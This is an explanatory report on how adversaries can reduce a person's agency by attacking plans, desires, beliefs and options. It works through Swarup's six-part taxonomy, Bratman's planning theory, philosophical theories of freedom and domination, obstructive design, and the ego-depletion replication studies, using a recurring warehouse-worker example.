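# How an adversary can reduce a person's agency: attacks on plans, desires, beliefs and options

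## Agency and six ways to attack it

Agency is the capacity to choose one's own goals and to make and carry out effective plans for them. Someone with agency can decide to change jobs, work out what the change will take, and go through with it. Other people can interfere at every stage. A controlling husband can hide the car keys, a government can flood the news with falsehoods, and a company can make a subscription so tedious to cancel that customers give up. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists study such interference under many names, including coercion, manipulation and deception. Each case involves an adversary, which is a person, organisation or system that aims to lower someone else's agency or to steer them in ways that reduce it.

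In the broadest sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, anything that causes a change in something else has agency, but philosophers usually reserve the term for intentional action. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, advise against looking for one canonical definition and list seven capacities instead. An agent can represent its surroundings and its own options, have goals, form expectations about what each option is worth, decide, plan, learn when expectations fail, and do all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room has a few of these capacities to a slight degree, while an adult human has all of them to a high degree. On this view, agency can decrease in one respect and stay the same in another, so a person may still be perfectly able to plan after losing the means of finding out what is true.

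### Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory of agency (1987) distinguishes between wanting, intending and planning, which ordinary speech does not clearly separate. A belief is something a person takes to be true about the world. A desire is a preference for the world to be a certain way. People have many desires at once, and some of them conflict. A goal is a desire the person has chosen to pursue. An intention is a commitment to do something, now or later, and is normally part of a larger plan.

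Such plans are partial. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe someone who decides to pick up a book at a shop and leaves for later which route to take and which credit card to use. The unfinished plan is already useful because it gives her a definite question to think about (how to get there) and lets her ignore options that would conflict with the errand. People have limited time to think and cannot foresee everything, so a detailed plan for the far future would mostly be wasted effort.

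On an older view, intentions are not a separate state of mind. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson explained an action by a desire and a belief that together cause it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. Saying that Larry goes with the intention of getting a haircut only describes his going in terms of that desire and that belief. This view has trouble with intentions about the future. A man can intend to write a book review before he has opened the book, when there is no action yet to redescribe. Davidson had come to accept this by 1978, as the same encyclopedia's *Intention* (2009) entry recounts.

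Intentions also differ from desires in that people can rationally want two things they know they cannot both do, but cannot rationally intend both. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and also wanting to finish his paper today. Intentions also settle questions that desires leave open. For example, someone who finds two holiday destinations equally attractive still has to pick one before booking a hotel. Most philosophers of action now agree that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs, though the simpler view that they do is still found in other parts of philosophy.

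This dispute bears on how many ways there are to attack someone. On the older view, the obvious mental targets are desires and beliefs. The planning theory highlights another, the slow process of turning an intention into a workable plan, which an adversary can ruin without changing the person's desires or beliefs.

Computer scientists turned the theory into a design for software, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, applied it to an air-traffic management system then under test at Sydney airport. The mental terms are labels for kinds of information in the program. "Beliefs" are its information about the likely state of the world, such as the wind. "Desires" are its objectives, such as landing a certain aircraft at 19:00. Unlike goals, as Rao and Georgeff define them, desires may be numerous and incompatible. "Intentions" are the course of action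 the program has currently chosen, which it stores so that it doesn't have to recalculate everything whenever the wind shifts. Many programming frameworks have since adopted the model, according to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025).

### An agent, an adversary and a warehouse worker

In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Samarth Swarup (2025) used the planning theory and the BDI model to classify the ways generative AI might harm people. The paper is a short proposal for a line of research, a "blue sky idea" in Swarup's words, and contains no experiments. In its central thought experiment, an adversary wants to reduce the agency of an agent that has beliefs, goals and plans. Swarup lists six things the adversary could do. The list below keeps his numbering, with names added for this report.

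- Plan blocking (A1): stop the agent's actions from succeeding.
- Planning disruption (A2): impair the agent's planning so that no effective plan comes out of it.
- Desire shaping (A3): influence what the agent wants, and which goals it picks, to suit the adversary.
- Discouragement (A4): make the agent believe that what it wants is out of reach.
- Corruption of belief formation (A5): damage the agent's ability to arrive at true beliefs, for example with misinformation, or by making good and bad information hard to tell apart.
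- Option restriction (A6): change the surroundings so that only bad options remain.

To illustrate the differences, suppose Mara works in a warehouse and plans to train as a nurse, but her manager wants her to stay.

The crudest attack is plan blocking, as when Mara's manager gives her a shift on the day of the entrance exam. She still wants to be a nurse, knows what she has to do and has a sound plan for doing it, but the shift makes the plan fail. The manager doesn't have to refuse her in person, because he can set the rostering app to reject every request to swap shifts that day.

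Planning disruption comes in earlier and keeps Mara from forming a usable plan for the exam, though nobody stops her from sitting it. He changes her hours at the last minute, week after week, until she cannot work out a timetable that has room for both work and classes. Software makes this easier, since an app can send out a new roster several times a day. A subtler version would use a tool she trusts, such as a study planner on her phone with the wrong application deadlines in it.

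Or he may try to change what she wants. He praises her in front of the others, lets her wear a supervisor's badge for a week and talks about the raise. The staff app can add to the appeal with ranks, points and a progress bar that ends at "team leader". If this works, Mara plans well and carries out her plan, but for a goal he chose. Desire shaping is probably the hardest of the six to judge from outside, because people often change their minds about careers and an honest manager might offer a promotion too. Philosophers disagree about when this kind of influence becomes manipulation.

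Discouragement changes Mara's belief that she can succeed without changing her desire to. The manager tells her that people like her never pass, or he sets up a dozen fake accounts to say so in an online forum for nursing applicants. The planning theory explains why this could be enough to make her give up her plan. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, holds that a person cannot rationally intend to do something while believing that they cannot do it. If Mara believes her manager, she is under rational pressure to drop the intention, however much she still wants to be a nurse.

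Discouragement gives Mara one damaging belief, but corrupting how she forms beliefs would also take away her means of checking it. The manager teaches her that the college's letters are sales talk and that he is the one who will tell her the truth. An electronic version of this attack might be a series of e-mails in the college's name, all with wrong dates, until she ignores the genuine ones as well. She will then have worse information for all sorts of plans, not just those about nursing.

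For option restriction, the manager can change the jobs available to Mara without changing what she believes or wants. She will need paid work while she trains, so he makes sure that every other job open to her is worse than the one she has. He might talk to the other employers about her, or give her a bad score on a hiring platform they all check. Mara then judges her options correctly and decides to stay.

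Swarup's adversary wants only to reduce the agent's agency, while Mara's manager only wants to keep a worker. Most real adversaries are probably more like the manager and reduce the victim's agency as a means to something else or as a by-product. The attacks also overlap in practice. A roster that changes every day will block some of Mara's plans and keep her from making others.

### The harms on Swarup's list

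Swarup applies the six attacks to harms that other researchers had linked to generative AI. Several concern democracy. Fake messages sent to legislators in bulk can distort their picture of what the public wants, and misinformation on social media can sway how people vote. Swarup puts both under A3, A4 and A5, together with misinformation during epidemics and other crises. The "liar's dividend" goes under A5. Once everybody knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and voters find it harder to judge. Erosion of trust in the democratic process and the increased threat of cyberterrorism fall under A6. When attackers corrupt an AI tool itself, the type of attack depends on what people use the tool for. Corrupting a scheduling or investment assistant, for example, would be A2.

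Some of the harms involve no adversary. For example, a person enrols in a programming course in the hope of an easy job, but by the time they finish, AI coding tools have cut the demand for programmers. Swarup counts this as unintended option restriction. He classifies automation bias (accepting a computer's advice uncritically) and selective adherence (following the advice only when it fits what one already thinks) as A2, because both lead to poor planning. He calls the gradual surrender of decisions to AI systems an extreme instance of A3.

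Swarup gives most of these assignments a sentence or less, and some are debatable. He treats a society that hands its decisions to AI systems as a case of desire shaping, but one could as easily say that its options have shrunk. He also names no particular harm under plan blocking, which may be the most familiar of the six attacks.

Swarup's larger claim is that generative AI makes these attacks more practical against whole populations. Most of them require an adversary with far more control and computing power than the victim, which he thinks made them impractical at that scale in the past. Generative AI lowers the cost of producing customised messages in large volumes, which helps most with A3 to A5. The claim is plausible as far as the cost of messages goes, but states ran censorship and mass propaganda long before there were language models, and cheaper messages are not necessarily more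 effective. A thought experiment cannot settle whether the attacks were impractical before generative AI or whether cheaper messages make them work better.

Swarup also draws lessons for the theory of agency, two of which affect how anyone could test his list. An agent that cannot detect an attack will keep making new plans as each one fails, so he wants the theory to include an agent's ability to monitor its own agency. He also wants the theory to be quantitative, so that researchers can tell whether an attack has lowered someone's agency. He does not expect a single number to work across fields, because whether a doctor has more agency than a lawyer depends on whether the problem is medical or legal.

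### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose Mara still works in the warehouse a year later. Any of the six attacks could have kept her there, or she could have freely changed her mind, and the payroll records would be the same in every case.

Part of the problem is conceptual, and only argument can help with that part. Suppose Mara has come to want the supervisor's badge wholeheartedly. We can't measure whether she has lost any agency until we have said what would count as a loss. But we can't learn from argument how often managers do such things or how well they succeed.

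With a formal model, researchers can work out what follows from stated assumptions and quantify it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Benjamin Boudreaux describes a model based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. He and his colleagues added AI systems to groups of human decision-makers and examined how the numbers of humans and AIs in the decisive coalitions changed over time. They could then begin to track the erosion of the humans' collective agency. Finding out whether real institutions behave like the model requires observing them.

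Experiments are the best way to establish cause. If researchers randomly assign people to a clear form or a confusing one, and fewer people finish the confusing one, the form is very likely responsible. But researchers must keep the attacks mild and short for ethical reasons, so the results may not apply to years under a manager like Mara's. Studies that observe online services and AI assistants in use are closer to ordinary life. They can show what companies and their software do to people, but usually not what those people would have done otherwise.

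Case records, such as court files and clinical histories, cover severe and lasting attacks that no ethics board would let a researcher carry out. But they include only the cases that came to light, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. Surveys are a better guide if people have noticed what happened to them. A worker can report that her shifts kept clashing with her exams, but one who learned to want the badge, or to trust nobody but her manager, may sincerely answer that no one interfered.

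## Arguments about blocked plans and restricted options

In plan blocking (A1) and option restriction (A6), the adversary changes what happens when a person acts but leaves her desires, beliefs and reasoning as they are. Philosophers have long discussed this kind of interference, usually as a loss of freedom rather than of agency. Freedom and agency usually, but not always, increase and decrease together.

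Swarup describes plan blocking as aimed at a plan the agent already has. Mara's manager must know or guess that she will sit the entrance exam on Thursday before he can block her plan by giving her a shift that day, and she may get round him by sitting it a month later. To restrict her options, he doesn't need to know her plans, because he arranges things so that no plan she could make will turn out well. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether she still has a decent plan available after the interference, in which case he has only blocked the one she had.

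The difference shrinks when the adversary keeps blocking one plan after another. A manager who gives Mara a shift on every exam day eventually leaves her no better off than if the college had closed. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, makes a similar point about prisons, that guards standing all around a prisoner hold him just as a wall would. The guards have to counter each attempt to leave (computer scientists call this counterplanning), whereas the wall is simply part of his surroundings.

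In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall gives an example that seems to involve both a blocked plan and restricted options, though no adversary causes them. A man has built his life around the family farm, and then competition puts farms like his out of business. His plan has failed, but he can still find other work, and someone who had never farmed might think his choices perfectly good. Wall calls the options a person needs to continue the life they have chosen "vital options", and argues that someone who loses them may no longer have enough options to live on his own terms. People who have put decades into a project usually can't just swap it for another. If that is right, the same job market can be a severe restriction for the farmer and a minor setback for his daughter, and counting the vacancies would not show this difference.

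### Removing, penalising and misrepresenting an option

Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, sorts interference by what it does to a single option. An adversary can remove the option, replace it, or misrepresent it. Mara's manager removes the option of sitting the exam if he locks her in the stockroom that morning. He replaces it if he threatens to fire her for going. She can still go, but going now means losing her job, which makes it a different and worse option that Pettit labels "X-minus". The manager misrepresents the option if he tells her that the college has cancelled the exam.

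An adversary coerces a person by replacing an option with a penalised version, so that the person will not choose it. For example, a lender may keep a labourer in debt bondage by threatening anyone who leaves. A reward is different because the person can turn it down. If Mara's manager offers her a raise to stay, she keeps all her existing options and gains a new one. Pettit adds that a "reward" she could not refuse would reduce her freedom just as a penalty would.

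Misrepresentation leaves the option open but changes what the person believes about it, so misrepresentation belongs with the attacks on belief (A4 and A5). The two outside attacks use removal and replacement. The manager can use either against a single plan or against every good option Mara has.

Philosophers disagree about which of these hindrances make a person unfree. Pettit sets out the disagreement with three questions. Must another agent have control over the choice? Must the hindrance prevent the person from choosing an option, or is it enough to penalise or misrepresent it? Must it affect the option the person prefers, or will any option do? The possible answers give eight theories, and Pettit discusses the three with the best-known defenders. Thomas Hobbes defended one in the seventeenth century, and Isaiah Berlin defended another in the twentieth. The third belongs to the republicans,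 a tradition going back to ancient Rome that includes Pettit and holds that being free means having no master.

| Theory | Must another agent have control? | Must the hindrance prevent the choice? | Must it affect the preferred option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | No, a natural obstacle is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin | No, but other people must impose the constraint | No | No |
| Republicans | Yes, though the agent need not use it | No | No |

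The theories differ on whether Mara is free. If her manager threatens to fire her for going to the exam, Hobbes would say she is free to go, since nothing physically stops her. If the manager locks her in the stockroom on a day when she meant to be there anyway, Hobbes would again find no loss of freedom, but she loses freedom under the other two theories. If a landslide closes the road to the college, only Hobbes would call her unfree.

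### The prisoner who comes to like prison

Pettit considers Hobbes's answer to the last question the weakest part of Hobbes's theory because of an argument that Berlin made against theories of this kind.

1. Suppose that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want to do.
2. A prisoner wants to leave and cannot, so he is unfree.
3. He then works on his own wishes until he would rather stay.
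4. Now nothing stops him from doing what he wants, so by the first step he is free.
5. But the door is still locked, and it is absurd to think that he has freed himself by changing his mind.
6. So the supposition in the first step is false. A locked door can make people unfree even if they have no wish to go through it.

Anyone who rejects the argument has to reject the fifth step and accept that contentment is a kind of liberation, which few political philosophers do. The prisoner's new wish is an adaptive preference, meaning one that formed because the alternatives were out of reach. Whether such wishes are a loss in themselves is a separate question, because Berlin's argument relies only on the door being locked.

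The argument also shows that Swarup's definition of option restriction is incomplete. The definition requires that only bad options remain, so it excludes cases where an adversary closes every option except a very good one. Setting out John Stuart Mill's view in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) objects to blocking every door but one, however noble the prospect beyond it and however kind the people who blocked the others. If agency includes choosing one's own goals, a person left with a single excellent option has lost some agency.

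Two present-day followers of Hobbes, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, can accept the whole argument. They agree with Hobbes that only physical prevention takes away freedom, but they drop his condition about preferences. On their view, the prisoner is unfree to leave whether or not he wants to. They still have to explain coercion, since a threat doesn't physically prevent anyone from ignoring it.

Carter and Kramer reply that a person's overall freedom depends on the combinations of actions open to them as well as on each action taken alone. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, gives the example of someone who is free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but is not free to do both because they are too far apart. Similarly, a mugger who says "your wallet or I'll stab you" leaves the victim free to keep his wallet, but not to keep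 it and also do all the things that people with stab wounds can't do. Carter and Kramer can therefore say that the threat reduces the victim's overall freedom. Pettit mentions the reply in a note and does not try to refute it.

Garnett thinks the reply deals with ordinary threats but not with empty ones. Suppose A implants a chip in B's heart and can kill B by pressing a button. B obeys A's every whim for five years. The chip then breaks without anyone noticing, and B goes on obeying for another five. B could have defied A safely during those last five years, so a theory that counts only prevention implies that B was free of A once the chip broke. Garnett finds this implausible because B is as much under A's will as before, and he concludes that freedom requires the absence of both coercion and prevention.

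Kramer describes a similar case but draws a different conclusion. Kathy's kidnapper forgets to lock the shed, and she never tries the door because she is sure it is locked. Kramer holds that she is free to leave but fails to use her freedom. For understanding agency, which verdict is right matters less than how the attack has changed. For the first five years, A restricts B's options. After that, although neither of them knows it, B has the options again, and only B's false belief keeps B from using them, which makes it a case of discouragement.

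### Too little to choose from

The arguments so far concern what an adversary does to particular options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz asked what range of options a person needs to be autonomous, by which he meant being part author of one's own life. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means not being coerced or manipulated by other people.

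Raz illustrated the condition about options with two imaginary cases. In one, a man has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and isn't in pain, but he hardly has room to move, and he can decide only whether to eat now or later, sleep now or later, or scratch his ear. In the other, a woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, so she has no chance to do or even think about anything else.

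Both of them have options. The man's are all trivial, so nothing he decides makes any difference to his life. The woman's decisions matter enormously, but every one of them serves survival. She is a particularly difficult case for anyone who equates agency with good planning. She plans all day and her plans work, so by that standard she is an outstanding agent, but she has no say in what the plans are for. An adversary could put someone in her position without blocking a single plan, for example by keeping a tenant so close to eviction that she has no time to think about anything but the rent.

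Raz also proposed a test for whether a range of options is adequate. The range must allow activities that over a lifetime "exercise all the capacities human beings have innate drive to exercise", such as moving about, using the senses and the imagination, feeling affection and occupying the mind. It must also allow the person to leave any of these capacities undeveloped. Wall objects that the test is too easy to pass. The Old Order Amish, a strict religious community, offer their members all of these activities, yet Wall doubts that they offer enough choice for an autonomous life. The test is also based on what humans in general need, so it may miss what a particular person needs, as the case of the farmer suggests.

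Giving a person more options does not always restore their agency. Wall gives the example of the sirens in Greek legend, whose song no sailor could resist. A sailor who gains the chance to hear it has one more option but less control over his life. Counting a person's options, or measuring them in bits as some formal models do, therefore sometimes mismeasures their agency.

Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, so a person who loses an immoral option loses nothing of value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong, and Wall thinks that some people need access to options that are immoral in some respect to have an adequate range. A government that removes only options it considers sinful could use Raz's principle to argue that it takes away nothing worth having, but on Wall's view it may still be restricting some people's autonomy.

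### The doorkeeper who never shuts the door

Berlin and the republicans agree that every door should be open, including the doors a person doesn't want to use. They disagree about a case in which all the doors are open and a doorkeeper could shut any of them whenever he likes, but never does. Pettit argues that the person is still unfree, because she gets through only as long as the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power standby control.

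Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. Roman republicans considered a slave dominated even if the master was kind. Pettit's modern examples are a husband who has powers that law or custom denies his wife, and an employer who may fire people at will. Even when the husband or employer is kind, the people under them depend on that kindness continuing.

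Pettit says domination comes in degrees, in reply to the objection that every strong passer-by would dominate everybody because almost anyone could interfere with almost anyone else. Domination is greater when the other person could interfere easily and safely, and when that advantage lasts for years, as it does for the only employer in town, rather than for a minute, as it does for a mugger in an alley.

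Carter and Kramer think they can explain the slave's position without a separate idea of domination. They grant that a kindly master might never interfere, but point out that he probably would if the slave disobeyed. They count that probability as a loss of freedom. Pettit objects that slaves are unfree by definition, not just probably unfree.

Goldwater takes a different line and denies that the kindly master leaves his slave alone in the first place. The argument starts from a prisoner who sits still. If a prison wall interfered with him only while he was pushing against it, he could free himself by not moving. That is absurd, so the wall must interfere with him the whole time. A law against doing something interferes in the same lasting way, and not only when the police arrive. (A law that nobody enforces is like a cell with loose bars, and may not interfere at all.)

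Suppose the slave wants an education, wants to keep his children from being sold, or wants to stop being a slave. A master who agrees to everything no longer has a slave, and one who refuses is interfering. If the slave has stopped wanting such things, his case is the same as the contented prisoner's. The law of slavery also binds him whatever his master is like. Goldwater makes the same reply to Pettit's example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Nora's doting husband denies her nothing that a banker's wife might expect, but she still lives under laws that give him broad authority over her. Goldwater concludes that domination is a severe and lasting kind of interference, which Berlin's theory can account for.

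The reply is convincing for slavery and for nineteenth-century marriage, where the law itself does much to restrict a person's options. It is less convincing where there is no such law. Mara's manager, for example, could refuse every shift swap she requests but has never refused one. Goldwater grants that the wide reading of interference could support either verdict on an employee like her.

Mara's agency may be easier to judge than her freedom. Pettit holds that it makes sense to ask whether somebody else controls a person's choice only if that person is able to take the option. Agency is a capacity, so the manager's unused power can make Mara unfree without making her any less of an agent. The power does lower her agency once she has to plan around it. If her Thursdays depend on the manager's goodwill, she will hesitate to complain about unpaid overtime, and she may not risk a course fee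 that she can't get back. But if she has never heard of the power and he would never use it, her plans are as good as they would be without it, though a republican would still want to take it away from him.

### Losses without an attacker

For Berlin, a loss of freedom must come from human action, but nobody has to have intended it. He says that coercion implies deliberate interference by other people, so a man who can't jump ten feet in the air, or can't read because he is blind, is not coerced. But someone too poor to buy bread may regard himself as a victim of coercion if he believes that other people have made the arrangements that keep him poor, and Berlin adds that people can play their part in oppression "with or without the intention of doing so".

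Swarup's example of the graduate who finds that AI tools have taken the programming jobs meets that looser standard. People built the tools, though not to ruin anyone's career. Wall's example of the man in the pit doesn't meet it, because the man fell in by bad luck and nobody pushed or tricked him. He still cannot lead his life on his own terms. Wall concludes that, compared with natural obstacles, interference by other people matters less to the value of our options than philosophers usually suppose. Pettit would describe the man as incapable rather than unfree, but would still want society to help people whose capacities are impaired by illness or poverty. On either description, the man has lost nearly all his agency, though nobody attacked him.

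Some cases lie between accident and attack. Poverty, sexist norms and one-sided bargaining rules have no aims, but they put some people at the mercy of others. Pettit calls this structural domination. Mara's manager did not create the shortage of jobs in her town, but his threat to fire her would be much weaker without it.

An adversary still affects what the victim can do about the loss. A pit doesn't get deeper when the man in it finds a foothold, but a manager who hears that Mara has found another exam date can put her on shift that day too. Making a new plan, the normal remedy for a failed one, may therefore not help her. Blame also differs. The farmer has an interest in keeping his way of life, but as Wall points out, it doesn't follow that he has a claim on others to preserve it, since that might be too great a burden on them. Mara's complaint against a man who sabotages her exam is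 much simpler.

Mara could also miss the exam because her bus broke down. That would be bad luck but hardly a loss of agency, since her plan for next month is as likely to work as this one was. The man in the pit also had bad luck, but he lost almost all his agency. Whether agency has gone down therefore depends on what the person can do afterwards, not on whether luck or an enemy caused the failure. A single failed plan is poor evidence of such a loss, and a run of failures in plans that would normally have worked is better evidence.

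A plan's success can also mislead an observer about a person's agency. Wall imagines someone who weighs up several options, chooses the best, and later learns that it was the only one she had. Her plan worked, but any other would have failed. To judge her agency, an observer would have to know what would have happened if she had tried the others.

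## Arguments about disrupted planning

Planning disruption (A2) affects how Mara works out her plans, unlike a blocked plan or a restricted option. Raz distinguishes manipulation from coercion in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes him as writing that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Bratman's theory describes in detail what plans do for people, and so what an adversary could damage.

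### What plans do

A partial plan like the bookshop errand saves thinking because it gives the planner a definite question to answer and rules out conflicting options. Bratman and colleagues add that a planner can take her plan for granted in the rest of her reasoning. For example, a woman who has decided to attend a meeting can arrange her day on the assumption that she will be there. Plans have to meet several requirements to be this useful.

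A plan can start out with gaps, but as the time to act approaches, it must come to include all the steps that the planner believes she needs. Bratman and colleagues call this requirement means-end coherence. She can put off working out these steps until the plan is in danger of failing without them, and an adversary can exploit this by withholding a detail until it is too late. Suppose the college wants to know by 1 May whether Mara will take day or evening classes. It was sensible for her to leave this open in January, but if her manager doesn't publish the summer roster until 2 May, she has to choose without knowing when she will be working.

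Her plans must also be consistent, meaning that she could carry them all out together if the world is as she believes it is. Gaps in plans can hide a conflict. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is consistent with a plan to buy a book, until one decides to pay for the book in cash. The manager can use such gaps by getting Mara to agree to things before the details are set. In March she promises to help with the stocktake, and in May he schedules it for exam week. Both commitments were reasonable when she made them, but now she has to break one.

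Plans also filter options. Once Mara has settled on nursing, she can throw away a leaflet for a welding course that meets at the same hours, because spotting a clash is much easier than weighing up two careers. But she still has to compare the options that fit her plans, so an adversary can overload her attention with those. Forty loan offers for nursing students, all with different fees and terms, would get through the filter and take up the evenings she meant to spend revising.

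Finally, plans must be fairly stable. If Mara reopens her plan whenever she hears news, it saves her no thinking, and she can't build other plans on it, such as booking childcare for the evenings when she expects to be in class. But she must sometimes be willing to reopen it, since nobody foresees everything. Bratman and colleagues illustrate the problem with Rosie, an imaginary robot sent to replace the picture tube in a broken display. If the only fault is that the contrast is turned off, reconsidering saves an expensive tube. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than the slightly better choice is worth.

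Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that whatever prompts an agent to reconsider must take much less effort than full deliberation, and will therefore sometimes be wrong. He proposes that an agent should reopen a plan when a conflicting option looks valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. An adversary could exploit any rule like this. Mara's manager, for example, only has to mention a large raise every few weeks. She grasps the figure in a second but needs an evening to work out whether the job would be better than nursing, so she loses those evenings even if she turns down every offer.

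Sticking to her plans would not necessarily help Mara. Cariani describes simulations by Kinny and Georgeff in which a software agent earned points by filling holes on a grid while new holes kept appearing. Agents that reconsidered only after finishing a task did better when the grid changed slowly, but agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast. If the roster changes daily, rethinking her plans daily may be the best Mara can do, but it still uses up time she needs for other things.

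To others, the victim of such attacks looks like a bad planner who double-books herself, leaves things late and keeps changing her mind. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Bratman regards the requirements on plans as demands of rationality, and that anyone who disregards them reasons incompetently about what to do. Mara hasn't disregarded them, but her colleagues see the same missed deadlines they would see if she had, and she may well blame herself.

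### Obstructive design

Some organisations disrupt planning through obstructive design, which means building forms, interfaces or procedures to make a choice the designer dislikes slow, confusing or tiring. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "sludge", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as deliberate efforts to make an action harder than necessary so that people won't choose it. The online version overlaps with "dark patterns", interfaces that steer users into choices they did not mean to make. Some dark patterns don't rely on delay or confusion, such as a box that is already ticked.

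An everyday example is a gym that lets people join at the desk in five minutes but makes them cancel by posting a letter to head office at least thirty days before the contract renews. Online, a woman might sign up for a month's free trial of a film service, intending to cancel before it ends. Her plan is partial, as plans normally are, because she has decided to cancel but not how. On the last Saturday of the trial, she finds the cancel button under "preferences", clicks through four pages of special offers and reaches a telephone number that nobody answers until Monday, the day after the trial ends. The company has taken advantage of her habit of leaving details for later, which normally serves her well.

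Obstructive design can make an option worse without disrupting planning. If a benefits office accurately says that its form takes three hours, an applicant can set aside Saturday morning. The option is worse, as it is under Pettit's penalties, but she can still plan for it. If she can't find out how many steps there are, which documents she needs or when the office will reply, she may be unable to make a workable plan however much time she has. An office can produce such a form through neglect or on purpose, and the applicant is equally badly off either way. Experimenters have tested how well deliberate obstruction works, and regulators have sued companies over it.

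### Wearing down self-control

A long form may also tire people until they stop acting on their own better judgment. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues in *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation* (2014) that an adversary can manipulate people in this way. He relies on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it once makes it harder to use again. On this theory, someone who decides the order of people's choices can put a temptation last, when their self-control is weakest.

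Brooks (2017), in *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*, describes Cholbi's supermarket example. A shopper who has decided on reflection to avoid chocolate and cigarettes spends an hour comparing prices, recipes and nutrition labels, then finds both at the checkout. Cholbi calls this "ambient manipulation" because the store has arranged the surroundings and nobody needs to be there to urge him on. If the shopper gives in, he forms an intention that doesn't reflect his considered values. His earlier resolution should have ruled out the cigarettes, but he encounters them when he is least able to apply it.

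Brooks accepts that this could happen but thinks Cholbi's explanation is incomplete. If depletion weakens the will in general, the shopper should find it hard to decide on anything, including buying cigarettes. Cholbi says that depletion produces desires that keep people from recognising their better judgment, but Brooks thinks he doesn't make clear why it would. Brooks also rejects Cholbi's conclusion that character counts for little in such choices. Aristotle distinguished temperate people, who would not want the cigarettes however tired they were, from incontinent people, who know better but give in. On this view, a tired shopper who gives in may be acting in character, and the same checkout threatens only some customers.

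The argument also depends on whether ego depletion is real, which psychologists have disputed for a decade. In the usual experiment, as Englert and Bertrams (2021) describe it in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, one group begins with a task that requires self-control and the other with a task that doesn't, and then both do a second task that requires it. The theory predicts that the first group will do worse on the second task. Psychologists express the gap as d, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, write that their own pooled analysis of published studies found a d of 0.62, a medium-sized effect, but that another team corrected for bias in small studies and got a figure close to zero.

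Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and found almost no effect (d = 0.04). Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the first task may have been too weak. Participants had to cross out the letter "e" under complicated rules without first getting used to crossing out every "e", so they had no habit to resist. Roy Baumeister, who introduced the theory, and his colleague Kathleen Vohs said in a reply quoted in Discover that they had approved the method only because there was no viable alternative.

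Vohs later led a larger test, using tasks that depletion researchers had proposed. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Some participants crossed out letters and then worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution, while the researchers timed how long they kept trying. Others wrote a story without using certain letters and then answered questions that required careful estimates. The effect was not statistically significant (d = 0.06), and the data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of about 0.30. When the researchers included the 30% of participants they had excluded under rules set in advance, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny (d = 0.08). The effect seemed larger among people who reported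 more fatigue.

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, used a much more demanding first task. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes stopping themselves from looking at things that appeared on a screen, then had to press a button for some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, d was between 0.31 and 0.35. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion made no difference. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, describes the effect as well established, emphasizes longer and stronger tasks, and extends the theory to planning.

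These results give only weak support to Cholbi's supermarket example. An hour of comparing labels is probably closer to the mild tasks than to the demanding one, and failing to hold back a button press is very different from abandoning a considered resolution. Cholbi's idea is more plausible for an adversary who can exhaust someone for weeks, as Mara's manager could with night shifts. The idea would then require only that very tired people plan badly, not a theory of limited willpower.

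### Tools that serve someone else

People do much of their planning in calendars, lists and apps. Swarup argues that tools extend agency because they add to what people can think through and do, which allows new desires and plans. But when people do part of their thinking with a computer, an adversary can attack them through it, so he counts a corrupted scheduling assistant as planning disruption.

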